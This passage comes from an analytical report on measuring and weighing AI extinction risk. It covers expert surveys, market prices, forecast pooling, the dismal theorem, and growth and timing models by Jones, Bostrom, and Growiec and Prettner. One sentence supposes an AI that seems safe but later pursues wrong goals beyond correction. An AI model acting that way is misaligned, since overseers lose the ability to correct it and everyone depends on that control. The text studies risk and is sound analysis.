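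The mean severities are almost identical, while the chance of catastrophic harm ranges from 12.8% to 21.5%, so a ranking by average harm would miss differences that a ranking by the worst outcomes would show. But the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophic harm, while their average severities clustered near the middle of the scale. The 95% interval for the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects the chance involved in who was on the panel, and the whole panel could still be wrong.

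None of these percentages can replace the 20% in Race, because the survey counts harms of very different severity as "catastrophic". The term covers more than a million deaths, a threat to humanity's existence, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, and several harms that are hard to measure, such as lasting authoritarian rule. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output, so it would barely lower today's world from its score of 100 on the outcome scale. The survey doesn't show how many of the catastrophes that experts had in mind for dangerous capabilities were extinction. The 21.5% would imply an extinction risk of about 0.2% if one in a hundred were, and about 11% if half were.

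A stricter definition gives much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues report a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of a million. The choice of respondents probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme events than forecasters with good track records, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

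Estimates for separate risks can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe without knowing how the risks are related. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm without new measures. If each of the 18 had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. The panel didn't estimate the combined chance, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

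The survey comes closest to comparing policies when it compares its two scenarios. New measures cut the estimated chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by about 44%, and below-target semivariance would fall by the same proportion if every catastrophe were equally bad. But each expert had to imagine what the measures were. The survey also left out the costs of the measures and the benefits of AI, so it can help rank the scenarios by safety but cannot show which is better overall.

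### Writing scenarios and borrowing distributions

An expert asked for the chance of "catastrophic harm from AI" has to imagine the catastrophe and then estimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues propose giving these jobs to separate groups. One group writes detailed stories of disasters that have not happened, and the other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. The proposal is modelled on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta. The government specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

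Each scenario has a yearly frequency and an average loss, which multiply to give an expected yearly loss. Adding up these losses, along with those from disasters that have happened, gives what Carpenter and colleagues call a "process-knowable" estimate of risk. An analyst who skipped this exercise would probably think of only some of the scenarios. If those accounted for 30% of the imagined danger, the analyst's estimate would miss the other 70%.

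Keeping the two groups apart helps because a vivid story can make a disaster seem likely, and underwriters who did not write it are freer to give it a frequency close to zero. But they have nothing to check their figures against, because the disaster has not happened. The estimate also leaves out every catastrophe that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who complete the exercise may become overconfident and underestimate what is missing.

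A planner who uses a downside measure needs separate estimates of the frequency and size of losses. On the outcome scale, a 0.1% yearly chance of losing 50 points and a 0.05% chance of losing all 100 have the same expected loss, 0.05 points. With a target of 100, however, the first adds 2.5 to the below-target semivariance and the second adds 5. Publishing only the expected loss would hide this difference.

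Perrier starts from data instead of stories. A company with no record of how often an AI system fails can borrow the distribution of a similar process, which he calls a lookalike, and adjust it. In his warehouse example, people take 10 units of time on average to pick an order. He assumes that an AI-driven robot takes 8, but that 2% of the time it fails badly and causes a delay drawn from a long-tailed distribution. He makes similar assumptions for forecasting and delivery, then simulates the whole chain many times.

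The table shows his results for two ways of linking the stages. The figures are losses, so higher is worse.

| Method | System | Mean | 5% value at risk | 5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked continuous outcomes | No AI | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Linked continuous outcomes | Full AI | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Steps between working and failed states | No AI | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
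| Steps between working and failed states | Full AI | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

Under the first method, full automation looks safer by value at risk and more dangerous by expected shortfall. The rare failures mostly lie beyond the 5% cutoff, where value at risk does not count them. Under the second method, automation looks worse on all three figures. These reversals come from the 2% and the long tail, which Perrier chose for illustration.

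A warehouse operator can replace initial guesses about robot failures with data as its robots fail. The risk of human extinction from AI is harder to estimate because no earlier technology has wiped out humanity. Earlier technologies can suggest how quickly AI might spread or how often it might cause ordinary accidents, which helps estimate the middle of the distribution, but the probability of the worst outcome still has to come from expert judgement.

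### Reading market prices

Investors lose money if they misjudge the future, so share and bond prices might contain information that surveys miss. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models one way fear of AI could raise the price of AI companies. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. Total consumption rises by 50%, but the share going to ordinary households halves, so their consumption falls by 25% while the dividends of AI companies more than triple. Households therefore buy AI shares as insurance, the situation a negative downside beta describes.

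In the model, with a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no danger of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. A risk of extinction makes AI shares less valuable as insurance. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because no investor survives to collect the dividends in those cases.

Prices in the model are almost the same with or without a risk of extinction. With a 0.8% yearly chance of a singularity that people survive and no extinction risk, the ratios are 21.2 and 12.3. Adding a 0.2% yearly chance of a singularity that causes extinction lowers them only to 20.5 and 12.0.

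AI agents wrote everything in Chen's paper except the preface and most of an appendix. According to the preface, a proposition about when households would choose to block AI is incorrect as written. The price ratios don't depend on that proposition.

For *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 and sorted their topics into seven broad kinds of risk. Four produced a usable daily measure of news. Shen then estimated each share's beta with respect to unexpected changes in each measure, and tested whether investors earned more on shares with higher betas.

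Only the misinformation measure was reliably connected with returns. Shares with high betas to it earned about 0.5% a month more than shares with low betas, after adjusting for other known influences. But this result may have little to do with misinformation, because the measure peaked when newspapers reported on the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' safety commitments. Shen suggests that it tracks how clear AI policy is.

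Three categories produced no usable measure, including the safety and failure of AI systems, the category most closely related to extinction. Shen therefore could not test whether investors think AI is safe.

Bond prices avoid some of these problems because a government bond pays the same amount whether or not AI companies succeed. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds before and after 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. In the July 2026 version, they report that long-term yields, the interest rates the bonds offer, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

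People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who doubt that they will be alive. Either belief should push interest rates up, so it is surprising that they fell. In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi find that the average release corresponds to a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or a drop of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. But "extreme outcome" includes both extinction and a world so rich that an extra dollar is worth nothing, which would combine 0 on the outcome scale with the very best futures. They also mention explanations that don't involve a change in either expectation, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save more.

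A deeper problem, which perfect data would not fix, is that the relative prices of assets may not reveal the chance of extinction. An asset's price is the average of what it pays in each possible future, weighted by how much investors value an extra dollar in that future. After extinction, an extra dollar is worth nothing to anyone. Suppose one asset pays $100 in ten years for certain, and another pays $200 if AI succeeds and nothing if it disappoints. If the two outcomes are equally likely given survival, and a dollar is worth the same in both, then ignoring interest, each asset is worth $99 when the chance of extinction is 1% and $80 when it is 20%, so the ratio of their prices is 1 in both cases.

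Andrews and Farboodi prove that the relative prices of any two assets that pay on the same date depend only on what investors expect if humanity survives. Extinction risk does affect the overall level of prices, as the fall from $99 to $80 shows, but faster expected growth or impatience could cause the same fall.

### Combining forecasts that disagree

Since markets are so little help, a planner will probably have to combine conflicting expert estimates. The order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose a policy leads to either 0 or 100, and one expert puts the chance of 0 at 1% while another puts it at 20%.

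For the first expert, extinction accounts for a fifth of the worst 5% of cases, so the expected shortfall is 80. For the second, it accounts for all of them, so the expected shortfall is 0, and the average of the two is 40. If the planner averages the probabilities first, the chance of extinction is 10.5%, so extinction again accounts for all of the worst 5% and the expected shortfall is 0. Averaging the expected shortfalls makes the policy look safer than averaging the probabilities does.

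Pooling the forecasts' probabilities before calculating expected shortfall never gives a higher value than averaging each forecast's expected shortfall. Averaging uses the worst 5% of every forecast, while the worst 5% of the pooled distribution can come mostly from the more pessimistic forecast.

Below-target semivariance doesn't have this problem. With a target of 100, it is 100 for the first expert and 2,000 for the second, and the average is 1,050. Averaging the two forecasts first gives a 10.5% chance of extinction and the same semivariance, 0.105 × 100² = 1,050. The two methods agree because semivariance is an average of penalties over outcomes, and the penalty for each outcome doesn't depend on the forecast.

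The same is true of the full score based on it. Earlier, two officials with λ at 1 scored Race at 192 and −1,680, because one put its chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other at 20%. A planner who thinks each is equally likely to be right should score Race at −744, far below Pace's 74.8. The planner would choose Pace because the pessimistic official expects racing to lose much more than the optimistic one expects it to gain.

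Even with a good risk measure, the result depends on how the probabilities are pooled. A simple average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, which gives a below-target semivariance of 1,050. Some forecasters average the odds instead, by multiplying them together and taking the square root. The odds here are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, so the pooled probability is about 4.8% and the semivariance is about 480. The simple average gives the alarmed expert much more influence, which makes sense if that expert might know something the other doesn't, but less sense if they tend to exaggerate.

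The figures from the survey of 272 experts are simple averages. An average of about 20% could mean that every expert said 20%, or that four-fifths of them said almost zero and the rest said almost 100%. A planner who has only the average can calculate the pooled expected shortfall, but not how many experts would consider the policy safe.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance about the lower tail can outweigh everything else in an analysis. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, presented what he called the dismal theorem. It concerns future consumption, C, with today's level set at 1. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the argument with a utility function that economists often use:

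U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Here η (eta) determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. With this function, one more unit is worth C^(−η) when consumption is C. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's consumption as it is to people today, and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth.

The amount a person would give up now for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future is the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures, multiplied by a discount for time. C^(−η) is very large in futures with very low consumption, so the average depends heavily on how quickly the probabilities of those futures shrink as consumption falls.

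If the logarithm of consumption followed a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability of deeper falls would shrink fast enough to keep the average finite. But researchers estimate the spread from limited data and can't rule out that it is much larger than their estimate. Allowing for this gives the distribution a fat tail, in which the probability of deeper falls shrinks slowly. Weitzman pointed out that the tail stays fat even after people have learned from the available evidence.

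The table illustrates the difference with invented probabilities and η at 2.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Chance, thin tail | Adds to average | Chance, fat tail | Adds to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion | 0.000003 | 0.0125% | 1.25 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | almost zero | almost zero | 0.0037% | 37 |

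With the thin tail, deeper falls in consumption soon add little to the average, but with the fat tail each row adds more than the one before, and the average grows without limit. A person would then give up any amount today for a little guaranteed consumption later. To keep the result finite, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, called D for "death". His theorem is that the average becomes infinite as D approaches zero.

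The simplest reply is that no loss is infinitely bad. If the worst possible loss is finite, the expected loss from catastrophe can't exceed that loss multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Expected utility theory also gives a reason to accept a bound. According to *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a utility function must be bounded above and below to satisfy the theory's conditions.

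A bound removes the infinity, but the answer still depends heavily on where the bound is. In the fat-tailed example, the three rows add up to about 38, but if consumption can't fall below a hundredth of today's level, only the first two count and the total is 1.35. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* notes that the floor is not completely arbitrary, because it can be related to the value that people place on reducing their own risk of death, which makes it a judgement about how bad death is. Millner, who also studied climate catastrophes, warns that the infinity can return in the step from individuals to society, because some standard ways of adding up welfare treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad for society even when every person's utility has a limit. He considers this result counterintuitive and proposes a different way of measuring welfare when population size changes.

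Extinction is the worst outcome on the scale, with a value of 0, so a fat tail can't extend to ever larger losses. All the probability that would have gone to those losses is concentrated at 0 instead, and the argument about the shape of the tail becomes an argument about a single number, the probability of extinction.

The floor therefore means a planner doesn't have to sacrifice everything to avoid a tiny risk. With λ at 1 and a target of 100, moving a one-in-a-million probability from extinction to an outcome of 120 is worth about 0.01 points. Moving 19 percentage points of probability, the gap between the two experts, is worth about 1,900 points. The planner can ignore very small errors in the estimate, but not disagreements as large as those between experts.

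The outcome scale has no ceiling, so the best futures can also produce an infinity. Suppose Race still has a 20% chance of extinction, but also a 40% chance of 400, a 20% chance of 800, a 10% chance of 1,600, and so on, with the chance halving each time the outcome doubles. Each of these infinitely many good outcomes adds 160 to the mean, so the mean is infinite. The below-target semivariance is only 2,000, so Race ranks first no matter how large λ is. An upper bound on utility, already suggested as a remedy for very large prizes, would remove this infinity too.

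## Models that weigh AI's gains against extinction

If utility has an upper bound, gains still have value, but no gain is large enough to justify every level of risk. Economists have used bounded utility to calculate how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI's potential benefits. Their answers, and those of a philosopher who counts years of life instead of money, range from a tiny fraction of 1% to 97%.

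### Jones's model of growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster economic growth against the danger that AI kills everyone. A journal later published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), but the figures below come from the 2023 version.

The model starts from the value of a year of life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. They usually value the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, who might live another 40 years, at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

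Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but also carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, running AI for one more year brings an expected loss of 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so the gamble is worth taking. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption, and they should stop running AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

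How long people should run the AI depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, as η did in Weitzman's argument. If γ is 1, which gives logarithmic utility, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and humanity would face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

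If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, the loss is 12% from the start, and the average American should not want the AI switched on at all. Poorer people might still want it. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth only two and a half years of consumption to someone who consumes half the average, so that person's loss is 5% and their gain is 10%. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to switch the AI on, because a year of life is worth more years of consumption to richer people.

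Jones's second version is closer to the choice among Halt, Limit, Pace and Race, because the danger comes all at once. With some probability p, everyone dies when AI arrives. Otherwise consumption grows faster from then on. Utility in any year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where c is consumption, with today's level set at 1, and being dead counts as 0. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed the constant ū, however rich people become. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. For γ = 2 this makes ū equal to 7, and the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Life today has a utility of 6, and life with infinite consumption has a utility of 7, only a sixth more.

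The model adds up utility over the whole future. It discounts later years by 1% a year after allowing for births, and 1% of people die each year, so the combined rate is 2%. If consumption grows at rate g and γ is 2, total welfare is

7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + g)

Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and the total is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the total is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. AI is worth the risk if (1 − p) × 341.7 exceeds 325, so p must be below 4.9%. With infinite consumption from the first day, the total is 350, and the cutoff rises only to 7.1%.

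The table gives Jones's cutoffs for three values of γ. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

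If γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. At γ = 1.01, utility is almost logarithmic, and an enormous gain can still justify an enormous risk. At γ = 2 or 3, going from very fast growth to unlimited wealth barely changes how much extinction risk people should accept.

Part of the reason is that people expect to get richer anyway. If the alternative to infinite consumption were today's standard of living forever, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide some of the same gain without the danger, which halves the cutoff to 7.1%.

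### Why counting only losses gives a cutoff of zero

Below-target semivariance, used alone with today's welfare as the target, gives a cutoff of zero in all twelve cells of the table. If nothing else threatens extinction, nobody in the model falls below today's welfare without AI, so measured risk is zero. With AI, measured risk is p × 100², which is positive for any positive p. Faster growth, infinite consumption and doubled lifespans don't reduce measured risk because they all lie above the target.

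A planner who minimizes below-target semivariance will accept one danger to reduce another, but will not accept any danger in exchange for a gain. As in the comparison of Halt and Pace, a background risk of extinction changes the planner's choice only if AI reduces that risk.

The full score, mean − λ × below-target semivariance, does count gains, but it counts them in a straight line. Compare a certainty of 100 with a gamble between extinction and a good outcome V. With λ at 1, the score favours the gamble if p is below

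(V − 100) / (V + 10,000)

The cutoff is 2.9% for V = 400, in the same range as Jones's figures for γ of 2 or 3, and 91% for V = 100,000. Bounded utility avoids such a high cutoff because people as rich as today's Americans already have most of the possible improvement in a year of life.

The bound depends on a judgment about what extra wealth can buy. People a hundred times richer than today might buy better food and bigger houses, and the benefit of having more of these probably does fall sharply. They might also buy things nobody can imagine yet, just as people in 1800 could not have imagined antibiotics. Jones takes values of γ above 1 from a large literature in macroeconomics, but nobody has observed how people value consumption at a hundred times today's level.

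### Longer lives

Because the bound limits only how good each year can be, people still gain from living more years, so halving the death rate raises the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the longer lives. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be about 26%.

Jones explains that deaths from extinction and deaths from disease are measured in the same units. A person who faces a one-in-four chance of dying now, but would otherwise live twice as long, loses years of life in one case and gains them in the other, so the comparison doesn't require converting money into life.

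In Jones's model, caring more about the future makes people more cautious, since extinction would destroy all of it, but only if AI does not lengthen lives. In that case, lowering the discount rate (net of births) from 1% to −0.45% reduces the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cutoff would fall to zero if the future were not discounted at all. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%.

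This strange result comes from the combined rate at which the model discounts future years. That rate is now 0.55% a year with the ordinary death rate and 0.05% with the lower one, so a future with AI is worth about eleven times as much as one without it. The birth rate stays the same when the death rate falls, so much of the extra value comes from a population that grows faster forever. In Jones's second example, a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the steady population, and a utilitarian who does not discount would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

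The 50% figure depends on the assumption that, without AI, no later generation will find another way to live to 200. If medicine would get there anyway in a century or two, then turning down the AI would deny longer lives to only a few generations, while extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. For someone who gives future people full weight, the acceptable risk would then be far below 50%.

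### Bostrom's timing models

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and considers only people who already exist. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes.

The simplest version has one step. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

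(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97%. If the gain is only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the limit is 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, it is 67%.

This version compares launching at once with never launching. Most people who want to slow AI down would like to wait until it is safer, and allowing for this changes the answer a great deal. Suppose that research cuts the danger by a fixed share each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best time to launch is when the danger has fallen to

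(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the danger shrinks. The 97% limit applies only if waiting does not reduce the danger. If research cuts the danger by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. If research halves the danger each year, the threshold is 3.4%.

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table shows the best delay for three levels of initial danger when safety work cuts the danger by 10% a year. The figures are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

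| Assumptions | Danger now 20% | Danger now 50% | Danger now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, risk aversion with γ = 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years reduces the value of the longer lives AI could bring. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the highest extinction risk at which developing AI now is better than never developing it drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting also justifies a longer wait when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is 14 years without discounting and 76 years with it.

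Risk aversion matters less. The 0.26 comes from surveys on how people value a longer life. It applies to years of life, so it isn't directly comparable to Jones's γ of 2 or 3, which applies to consumption. At 0.26, the value of each additional year falls slowly, and the total value keeps growing without bound. Using 0.26 in the original comparison of 40 years with 1,400 would lower the limit only from 97% to about 93%.

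The danger that remains at launch is still high in these models. If safety work cuts it by 10% a year, people in the model with risk aversion (the last row of the table) launch at a danger of 18% to 21%, about the same as Race's. Faster safety progress lowers the danger at launch far more than greater caution does. If research halves the danger each year, people launch after two to four years, at a danger of about 4%.

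In another model, safety research is fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system. One scenario has five years of slow progress, followed by about four months in which the danger falls at a rate of 70% a year, then a year at 25%, then slow progress again. If the danger is 20% at the start of the five years, the best pause after the system is ready is about nine months. If people could also choose how fast to reach that point, the best policy would be to skip the five slow years and then pause for about 16 months, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

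These pauses are short because the model counts only people alive now, and one in forty of them dies each year. An effective treatment for aging that did not require superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful. If death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system was ready, future years were discounted at 1.5%, and the initial danger in the same scenario was 80%, the best pause would be 22 years.

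### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of whose interests to count. Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that the far future matters, yet his 2026 paper leaves out everyone who has not been born. Bostrom acknowledges this in the paper and leaves the other perspective for later work. Häggström regards that as avoiding responsibility, since readers may act on the published analysis before anyone writes the rest.

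The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note conceding that other important factors would have to be considered and that the second analysis "might never get done". The paper also says that its models alone do not support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. These caveats answer the charge that Bostrom recommends a launch at 95% risk, but they don't tell a government how to use the result.

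Häggström also complains that the models replace people's preferences with their expected well-being. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not say 20% or even 1%. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but he expects its effects to cancel out roughly, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake. That argument covers only relatives who are already alive, and no opposing wish cancels the wish that humanity should continue.

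Häggström's last objection is about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom's models do not include consent, but they suggest that people who are young and comfortable might refuse, since they gain less from an early launch than people who are old, sick or poor.

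Another problem arises from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second bargain, and it is hard to see why the first should be better. The second would leave about 240 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild, while the first would most likely leave nobody.

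One can defend the model against part of this criticism. It shows when launching would raise life expectancy, which doesn't establish that launching would be right. Killing 97% of people on purpose is different from allowing a dangerous technology, and it would produce extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, which some people mind more than unequal chances. These replies give reasons to reject the certain deaths, but none of them makes the gamble with extinction acceptable.

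Jones's model has the same feature. He notes that it treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person faces the same 10% chance of dying either way. He adds that many people feel the two should be treated differently, and that doing so could lower his cutoffs.

Because below-target semivariance squares the shortfall, it ranks a chance of extinction as worse than the same expected number of deaths in futures where humanity survives. Suppose the target is 100, the death of a tenth of humanity lowers the outcome to 90, and extinction lowers it to 0. If a tenth of humanity is certain to die, the semivariance is 10², or 100. If there is instead a 10% chance of extinction, the semivariance is 0.1 × 100², or 1,000, which is ten times as high.

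A person might also deny that extra years keep their value. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view that caps the value of a lifespan, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond that. He accepts that this view would make the best delays significantly longer, but rejects it because he thinks people value old age less only because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people value their last year, but it provides little evidence of how much they would value a thousandth year.

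### A much lower cutoff

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same kind of utility function as Jones but reach a far more cautious conclusion. Their main case sets θ (theta), a measure of risk aversion that works like Jones's γ, to 1.5. It also assumes a 3% discount rate and that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is about 0.001% if θ is 2, and 45% if θ is 1.

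Jones's cutoff is 4.9%, even with a smaller jump in growth and a higher risk aversion (γ = 2 rather than 1.5). The gap comes mostly from how the two papers value a year of life. Jones sets it at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive and assume that life at that minimum is worth no more than death. Their published cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level their utility function is almost at its upper bound, so further consumption adds hardly any utility.

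With θ at 1.5, these assumptions make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. At Jones's figure for American consumption, that is about $17 million, nearly seventy times his estimate of $250,000 for a year of life. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, roughly Jones's estimate, and the other assumptions stay the same, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

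Jones's figure has better support because it comes from what people pay to avoid danger. But those payments concern small risks to one person, and someone might reasonably put a higher value on the survival of the species. Any claim that society should accept a 0.28% or 16% risk depends as much on this value as on risk aversion.

Growiec and Prettner also consider delayed dangers, such as an AI that seems safe at first but turns out decades later to have the wrong goals, when nobody can correct it. In their main case, the planner should accept an AI that is certain to lead to extinction only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If θ is 1, 42 years is enough. If the yearly danger keeps growing as the economy grows, a planner with θ at 1.5 should never accept the AI.

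### How much to spend on safety

A planner can use a cutoff to decide whether to accept a given danger, but a government can also pay to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much of its consumption humanity should give up, every year forever, to remove the danger completely. For a 10% risk of immediate extinction, they find that humanity should give up 87.5% with θ at only 1.

Such a large sacrifice is plausible in this calculation because the economy grows by 30% a year. People who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years and would keep getting richer. The 87.5% figure is the most that complete safety could be worth. A government should spend far less than that if the first billion dollars removes most of the danger, or if no amount of money removes it.

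The same calculation gives lower figures for smaller risks. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, complete safety is worth about 25% of consumption a year in the main growth case, and at least 12% under every combination of growth and discounting they tried. They compare this with an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and conclude that the world spends far too little.

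Jones took up the spending question in another paper in 2025. Growiec and Prettner note that he again treats the danger as a one-off event, so that paper does not cover the delayed risks in their model. Jones's earlier work values a life at $10 million. At that value, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $10 to each American, or more than $3 billion to the United States. This estimate leaves out future generations and any gains from AI, so even somebody who rejects everything else in these models has a reason to spend much more than $50 million, provided the money would reduce the danger.

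### When gains change the ranking

Jones's utility function can also rank the four invented policies if 100, 120 and 400 are treated as levels of consumption rather than points on the outcome scale, where equal distances already matter equally. The table shows each policy's expected utility, scaled so that keeping today's world for certain scores 100. The last row uses the much higher value of a year of life that Growiec and Prettner's results imply.

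| Utility function | Halt | Limit | Pace | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 1 | 99.1 | 97.9 | 106.0 | 98.5 |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 103.7 | 90.0 |
| Jones, γ = 3 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 102.6 | 86.3 |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | 99.10 | 95.04 | 99.08 | 80.2 |

When a year of life is worth six years of consumption, Pace comes first at every γ in the table, because its gains easily outweigh a danger 0.1 percentage points higher than Halt's. In the last row, the gains are worth so little that this small difference in danger puts Halt first. Halt also comes first when a planner minimizes below-target semivariance with a target of 100. Gains can therefore drop out of a safety comparison either because a planner leaves them out on purpose or because the chosen utility function makes them negligible.

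Race ranks third or last in every row, but its rank depends on its 20% danger. Race would rank above Pace if its danger were below about 7.8% at γ = 2, or 4.9% at γ = 3.

Longer lives would change the ranking more than any of these values of γ. If the outcome of 400 also doubles everyone's lifespan, and nobody discounts the extra years, its utility counts twice. With γ at 2, Race scores 180 and Pace scores 126, and Race stays ahead until its danger reaches 44%. But if Pace's outcome of 120 eventually doubles lifespans too, and the delay does no harm, Pace scores 207. A planner who counts only people alive today can't ignore the delay, since many of them would die before the treatments arrived, but one who counts later generations equally could treat it as a small loss and choose Pace.

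## Giving extra weight to worse outcomes, including those worse than extinction

Jones assumes that extra wealth is worth less and less, which stops large gains from justifying almost any risk. Another way to do this is to leave the value of each outcome alone and give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities. The best-known theory of this kind is risk-weighted expected utility, which Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, applies to decisions about global warming. The theory shrinks the weight of gains but, unlike a downside measure used alone, never sets it to zero.

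### How the weighting works

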